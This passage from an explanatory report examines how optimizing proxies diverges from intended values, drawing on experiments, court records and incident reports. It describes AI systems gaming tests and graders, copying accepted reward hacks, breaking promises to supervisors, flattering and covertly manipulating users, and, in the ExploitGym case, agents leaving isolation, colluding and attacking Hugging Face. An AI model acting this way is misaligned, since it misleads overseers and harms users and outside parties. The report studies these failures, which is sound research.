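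The reference in this experiment was a model, so the result shows that optimizing one model's score can lower another's, but not whether people would have disliked the later answers. The 2024 paper found a similar curve in training methods without a separate reward model, but it also used a model, GPT-4, as the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. The work by Gao and colleagues is strong evidence that the rise and fall happens, but weak evidence about where the peak lies for human users.

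Gao and colleagues increased the pressure step by step and measured the reference throughout, so their experiment is one of the most direct tests of how pressure affects the gap. Moderate pressure improved the result, as it did with the teacher's hours.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the score came from an audience choosing between competing messages. The title alludes to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou set up three simulated markets:

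- In sales, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a sales pitch.
- In elections, it read a candidate's biography and wrote a campaign statement.
- On social media, it read a news article and wrote a post about it.

Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The language model GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 invented people, each with a short biography. Each audience member saw two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

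El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it, and trains the model to imitate both. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. This can teach the model which parts of a message worked, while the audience's choice alone shows only which message did better overall.

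The researchers measured harm separately, using GPT-4o to compare each message with its source and flag false or harmful content. The table lists each gain beside the main harm for the same model and method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Market and harm | Model | Method | Gain (points) | Flagged messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
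| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
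| | Llama | Text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Harm increased in ten of the twelve rows, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The other two rows were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell under both methods. Populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, which El and Zou also measured, rose for both models.

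One of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, while the article said at least 78. The count of disinformation therefore includes small factual errors as well as serious fabrications.

The abstract reports that a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. These percentages have different baselines. The first means that the trained model's posts won 57.5 percent of the comparisons, so it does not measure clicks or time spent. The second is relative to the untrained model's low rate of disinformation. Disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, or roughly three more posts in every hundred. GPT-4o detected no disinformation in more than 95 percent of the trained model's posts.

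Both of those figures come from Qwen with text feedback, but the abstract's other headline pairs combine different runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3 percent gain with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. That gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent. For elections, it combines a 4.9 percent gain for Llama using text feedback with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen using rejection fine-tuning. Disinformation rose by 26.2 percent in that Llama run. Matching the runs therefore makes the harm look smaller in sales and larger in elections.

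El and Zou checked their simulated results against real people once, by having them compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. This supports the gain in sales for one model and one training method, but it doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because of the false claims. El and Zou did no such check for elections or social media.

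The harms were less consistent than the gains when El and Zou changed how they described the simulated audience. With age, income and similar attributes in place of biographies, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased on average. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated audience also judged the messages without seeing the product description or the article, so the model faced no penalty for a false claim. A real customer can return the watch case or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabricated information. The simulation is probably closest to settings where people read a claim once and never check it.

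GPT-4o's judgments are also somewhat uncertain. El and Zou compared them with human labels on 20 messages for each kind of harm, and the two mostly agreed. With so few messages, the comparison could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 percent, which is as high as several of the rates in the table. But false alarms would not explain an increase unless training also made honest messages look more suspicious.

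*Moloch's Bargain* supports the existence claim within its simulation, because the models did better on the proxy while a separate measure got worse. It also bears on optimization pressure, since it compares the same model with and without training. But it tests only one round of training, so it cannot show whether harm keeps growing. Bigger gains also did not reliably bring more harm. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, while its win rate hardly moved.

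### Advice that people like

Bad advice cannot harm simulated customers, but experiments with real users can compare how much people like an adviser with how the advice affects them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in 11 AI models and ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or one that did not flatter them. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

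An exploratory analysis suggests one reason. The sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person and considered that person's point of view less often. A user who hears only about their own side has less reason to think they owe anyone an apology. Cheng and colleagues did not vary this feature on its own, so this is only a possible explanation.

The experiment is good evidence that goals can fall short of the values behind them. A company might use quality ratings, trust and return visits as proxies, and all three were higher for the adviser that left people less ready to make peace. However, the study measured what participants said they were willing to do, so it does not show how many relationships suffered. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on these ratings, so they did not test whether more pressure to please users would make flattery worse. OpenAI's withdrawal of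 an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that the problem can reach a widely used product.

Users' approval would be a safer proxy if people could tell when an adviser was working against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether people can, in an experiment with 233 participants published in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), participants considered ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three worse ones.

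Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first adviser was neutral. The second had instructions to pursue a hidden objective, scored as 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the best. The third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics.

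The two advisers with hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The probability rises by a smaller factor. For example, if 20 percent of people would have preferred the worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that share to about 56 percent. The largest shifts Sabour and colleagues found were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

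Most participants still called these advisers helpful:

| Decisions | Neutral adviser | The two advisers with hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

Participants did rate the misaligned advisers lower, and some mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. But in the emotional scenarios, one of the two misaligned advisers scored within a percentage point of the neutral one, so a company choosing between those two by user satisfaction would have almost no reason to prefer the neutral adviser.

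Explicit tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The group's earlier preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), described manipulation as covert influence that often exploits a person's biases and emotional weaknesses. If the later results hold, a rule banning particular tactics would miss much of the problem, because a model with the wrong objective could steer people without using them.

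The researchers chose the bad objective on purpose, so this is a case of direct alignment without social alignment. It does not show that ordinary training produces such advisers. The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile, which a real service may lack. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites another study in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations, though that study measured only short-term changes.

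### Coding agents that copied an accepted shortcut

Automatic tests avoid the weaknesses of human approval, but a test can be wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the bad test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

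The design shows the gap clearly because the code cannot both pass every test (the proxy) and be correct (the intended value). Vaid registered the plans in advance and ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that showed what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheating submission that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

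A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence. This is close to the popular form of Goodhart's law, because the sentence turned the same tests from a check into a target.

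Agents might copy a teammate's accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission, or simply because the cheat shows them how to pass. The evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a note was added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code was unchanged, so the acceptance mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

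Warnings worked best early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

Cheating also carried over to new work, within limits. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem were then given a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time and the others 2 percent. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

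Models differed widely in how they responded to an accepted cheat in the record. A single one raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The developer alone does not explain these differences. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

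Vaid's results support the existence claim for models already released. They do not show how common such cheating is in ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Language models also made the final judgement about which submissions were cheats, though they were not told which condition each came from.

The results also don't test amplification, because Vaid changed what agents saw but not their training. They do show how the harm from one bad test can multiply when agents share their work. A check on a single agent would have missed most of the cheating that Vaid found, and companies already run agents in large groups, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

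### Models that learn what the grader wants

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tracked OpenAI's o3 model through a long run of reinforcement learning, which makes their work relevant to amplification. The training was meant to improve capability, and the versions they studied had no safety training.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined the written reasoning of o3 and newer models. During part of training, these models reasoned more about how a task might be graded or monitored, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. Models can think about a grader without cheating. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as saying that successful reward hacking stayed very low over this period and that such reasoning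 is not harmful in itself.

Written reasoning is also incomplete, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures behaviour, testing whether a model acts differently if it believes that the grader rewards something else.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The opposite wishes matter because a model that learned only about the grader might assume everyone else wanted the same thing.

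Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

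More training made the model follow the grader much more closely. The later model broke more promises than the early model when it believed that breaking them would earn a reward, and fewer when it believed that honesty would. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. Following the grader more closely would be welcome if the grader were perfect, but it makes any flaw in the grader more harmful.

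Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. They tested models from four stages of training on 14 coding tasks. On average, later models sided with the grader more often, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of those three, the results changed little across the stages, which makes it less likely that later models were simply better at absorbing the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two.

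They found a similar effect in models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The change would not have shown up in how often the models reasoned about the grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 each reasoned explicitly about it in 30 to 32 percent of cases.

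This is the best laboratory evidence so far that more training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early model break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Users never received these versions of o3, so the experiment does not show how much of the tendency remains after safety training.

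*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight environments in which a model could exploit a flaw in the task. All four exploited flaws more often after the training, by between 32 and 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a rise of 170 percent could mean going from 10 exploits in 100 attempts to 27.

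Such training makes models better at solving problems and also puts more pressure on them to score well, so comparing models before and after training cannot separate the effects of capability and pressure. *Coding or Cheating?* describes coding agents that search a project's history for the official fix, or look through the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code. It argues that this is a "learned shortcut" that models pick up during such training, in environments that leak the answer, and not a sign of intelligence.

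The comparison of model pairs gives this view some support. Reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate by an average of 301 percent in the coding environments but only 43 percent in the others, and coding is where companies train models heavily against automatic tests. If leaky environments are the main cause, developers could reduce reward hacking by repairing them, without making their models less capable. The smaller rise outside coding is harder to attribute to leaky environments. Either models carry the habit over from the tasks where they learned it, or better problem-solvers find more flaws to exploit. Training equally capable models in leaky and in sound environments would help distinguish these explanations.

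## Court evidence and incident reports from technology companies

Leaked memos, documents that companies have to hand over in lawsuits, and companies' own accounts of their failures can show what managers knew about a gap and why they left it alone. Experiments with feeds and language models can measure the gap but can't show either of these things. The company records are selective, because leakers and lawyers tend to pick the most damaging documents, and a company that writes about its own mistake decides how much to admit.

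### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He wanted the service to be good for people's well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on it. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, Facebook's personalized stream of posts, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

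The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared users would eventually leave.

Facebook measured how "meaningful" each interaction was by giving it points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

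These points favoured posts that start arguments, as did Twitter's heavy weight on replies. Before the multipliers were applied, a long insult earned as many points as a long message of congratulation.

The change did what Facebook hoped on the business measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and Fortune (2018) put the drop from changes to the feed at roughly 5 percent. But tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. One internal memo also recorded, as a benefit, that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

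In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed article about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Facebook data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

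Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had reason to blame the ranking, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its insults. Neither had a comparison group. The user surveys are better evidence, and so is the finding by Germano and colleagues that hostility rose after the update among people who got political news online. The documents are most convincing about what managers knew, because the warnings in them have dates.

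Facebook's staff also proposed remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the software predicted people would pass along in long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she told colleagues afterwards that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the proxy score that was causing the trouble, and Facebook was now using it to decide whether to make further changes.

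In August 2021, about three years after the first warnings, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics.

The company's main public reply was that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the staff memos made the narrower claim that the ranking had made political and news content on Facebook worse. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson added that research showed that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. This supports the original aim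 but does not address the objection that the points also rewarded arguments between strangers.

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and had not understood how the change might backfire. The drop in time spent supports his account, because a company interested only in engagement would have been slow to give up that time. Carelessness or the difficulty of measuring connection could explain the gap in early 2018, but not the decision in 2020, when managers had a partial remedy that had worked in tests and declined to extend it if it reduced engagement too much.

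### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, blamed the platforms for anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). A further $3 million in punitive damages followed a finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*).

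Most of the internal documents came from Meta. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* gives a detailed account of them, including material that the former employee Frances Haugen had leaked in 2021. Several show a goal and a value side by side:

- Instagram set a target of 40 minutes of use per person per day for 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 minutes by 2026. Meta's own researchers had found teenagers who wished they could spend less time on the app but could not stop.
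- A strategy document advised that "if we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Instagram's minimum age was 13.
- An unpublished study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, called Project MYST, found that time limits and parental supervision had little measurable effect on compulsive use. Meta gave parents and teenagers no warning based on it.
- Meta allowed filters that alter a user's face although employees and 18 experts had raised concerns, as Duffy reports.

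Haugen's documents also included a 2019 presentation stating that Instagram makes body image issues worse for "one in three teen girls". Figures like this come from asking girls what they think caused their feelings. They are good evidence that Meta had been warned, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because the research did not compare these girls with similar girls who did not use Instagram. In May 2021 Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, described the effects on teenagers' well-being as "quite small". Messages in which employees compared Instagram to a drug show that some staff were alarmed, but do not measure its effects on users.

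Meta argued that Kaley's difficult childhood had caused her problems. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, replied that such a childhood gave the companies more reason to protect her. Project MYST partly supports his reply, since it found that children who had lived through family instability or bullying were especially prone to compulsive use. A hard childhood could therefore have made her more vulnerable to the app as well as harming her directly.

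YouTube argued that it is a streaming service rather than a social media site, and that Kaley's account showed only short daily use. Lanier answered that she often watched without logging in. Both companies pointed to safety features for young users. Mosseri testified that social media use can be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive".

The companies also relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects them from legal responsibility for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by challenging design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment's free speech guarantee barred claims about addictive design, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

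### What a verdict on one person can establish

A jury's verdict concerns a particular plaintiff and doesn't estimate how many people a product harms. On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors answered seven questions. The two about cause concerned only whether YouTube's negligence and its failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. Another concerned whether the design was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. The jury answered yes, but it didn't have to find a rate of harm. A product that seriously harms one teenager in ten thousand could lead to the same verdict as one that harms one in five.

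Kaley was one of a large group of people who had sued because they believed the platforms had hurt them, and hers was the first of those cases to reach a jury. She was therefore not a random user, and estimating a rate for all teenagers would require a representative sample and a comparison group.

The form also reveals less about the company's knowledge than headlines suggest. Its question is whether YouTube knew or should "reasonably have known" of the danger, so a yes may mean only that YouTube ought to have found out. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud goes further, but it still concerns only this case.

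The verdict supports the existence claim for one person and for the product as a whole. It does not show what effect ranking had on its own, because the case was about design features such as autoplay, which a chronological feed could also have.

### Appeals and settlements

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026 and YouTube on 13 July. Their detailed arguments were to follow in later filings (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). An appeal court could still decide that Section 230 covers these design features. In a separate case brought by US states, the federal Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in August because it came too early, so it did not decide the question (EPIC, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*).

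By early November, no second jury in Los Angeles had decided a young user's claim. In the next case scheduled for trial, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. The second trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. first and with K.D.B. days later, on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

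The largest settlement came in August, when Meta resolved the states' claims a day after Mosseri testified. Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) values the settlement at $17.1 billion, while news reports give about $18 billion. Roughly $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

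A settlement does not establish that a company caused harm, since the company may pay to avoid legal costs or the risk of a larger loss. Settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes. The plaintiffs get money sooner, but the public learns less about what the companies knew.

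### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

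In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that the weights on those signals shape the result. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

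Four kinds of check failed to stop the release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

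The user trial could not have been an independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the trial. The Society of Actuaries made a similar mistake when it judged hospital algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

The expert testers provided separate evidence, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this "the wrong call". The intended value was clear, because the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

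OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the training data. OpenAI's account also includes no test of a model trained with every change except the new ratings, which would show how much the ratings contributed. But the explanation is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues later found in controlled experiments that people rate flattering advice more highly.

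OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy. Measuring it should catch flattery that users come to regret, but may miss flattery they never recognise.

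### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the scorer worked.

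The trouble began with tasks that, unknown to the benchmark's developers, could not be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass, and within hours they found a method of producing the expected answer to any task. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Much of their later work, including the attack, came from trying to get past the check they expected.

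As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents were optimizing for a grader they had partly imagined. If they had known how the scorer worked, they would have had less reason to attack anyone, but they could also have passed the test without solving any of the faulty tasks.

In his summary, published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer. Others wanted solutions to their particular tasks or access to shared equipment. The agents tried to disguise their cheating but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

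These conclusions have limits, partly because agents' written reasoning may leave out some of what drives them. The researchers had so much text to analyze that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as "often-unreliable", and their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI chose which dates the research covered and could remove confidential details, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

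### Narrow metrics or capable agents?

In an article for Social Europe, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that companies use reinforcement learning to train their models to relentlessly maximize imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and task completion rates, and that this produces cheating, sycophancy and overconfident wrong answers. He calls this pattern "distorted intelligence". He compares it to social media companies' earlier pursuit of growth and a few narrow metrics, and expects the same mistake to do more harm with AI because the systems are much more capable.

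Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. He compares AI to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, while others, he writes, picture a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel. He also asks whose objectives count, since the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers and of people in poorer countries. This is the problem of social alignment, as distinct from direct alignment, and he warns that preventing rogue AI would not solve it.

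The METR findings support him on motive. The agents were preoccupied with their score, and many knew the attack was outside their assignment. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues also give his view some support, since longer training made a model follow its grader more closely.

Acemoglu suspects that the misbehaviour arises because each round of training on a new task distorts the rest of the model, but he concedes that nobody can know this for sure. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

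A narrow metric also doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that others could learn from the result, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Acemoglu quotes the reasoning of one agent, which mentioned that "peers" were already taking part. Vaid likewise found in coding experiments that agents copied each other's cheats that had been accepted.

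Wijk and colleagues put more emphasis on what the agents could do together. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran on each model.

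The two explanations are compatible. The scoring gave the agents a goal, and their capability and persistence determined how far they got. A weaker agent with the same faulty task would probably have failed and stopped. In Acemoglu's own comparison, bad brakes are more dangerous in a faster car. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same faulty tasks to models of different ability, and then giving one model the same tasks under different scoring rules.

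Acemoglu proposes simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and models that each work in one clearly defined domain. The incident casts doubt on this remedy because ExploitGym was already a narrow task in a single domain, and a correct answer was simple to check. The agents still found a way to fake the answers within hours, and the harm reached another company. Acemoglu could reply that these were general-purpose models, but a model trained only for hacking would also have had the relevant skills.

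### Who gained from the gap

The four cases differ in whether the gap helped or hurt the company that set the goal.

| Case | Effect of the gap on the goal-setter | What happened after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Gained comments and daily users | Partial change in 2020, wider tests in 2021 |
| Instagram and teenagers | Gained users and time on the app, and later faced lawsuits | Internal research by 2019, automatic restrictions for teenagers in 2024 |
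| GPT-4o update | Gained approval in a small trial, then had to withdraw the product | Reversed within days of release |
| ExploitGym agents | Lost a valid test result and had its own systems compromised | Outside investigators at work within three weeks |

The gaps that brought in users lasted for years after staff had described them. Robodebt, which brought in money for the government, also lasted for years. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but it had little to gain from keeping a model that was publicly embarrassing it.

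Four famous cases cannot prove a rule, and they differ in other ways. OpenAI could restore an older model overnight, and anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation. Harm to a teenager's mental health builds up slowly and has many possible causes, so even a well-meaning company would take longer to recognise it.

A loss also does not guarantee a quick correction. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has said agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. A company can act on its own interests only after it notices a gap and understands its importance.

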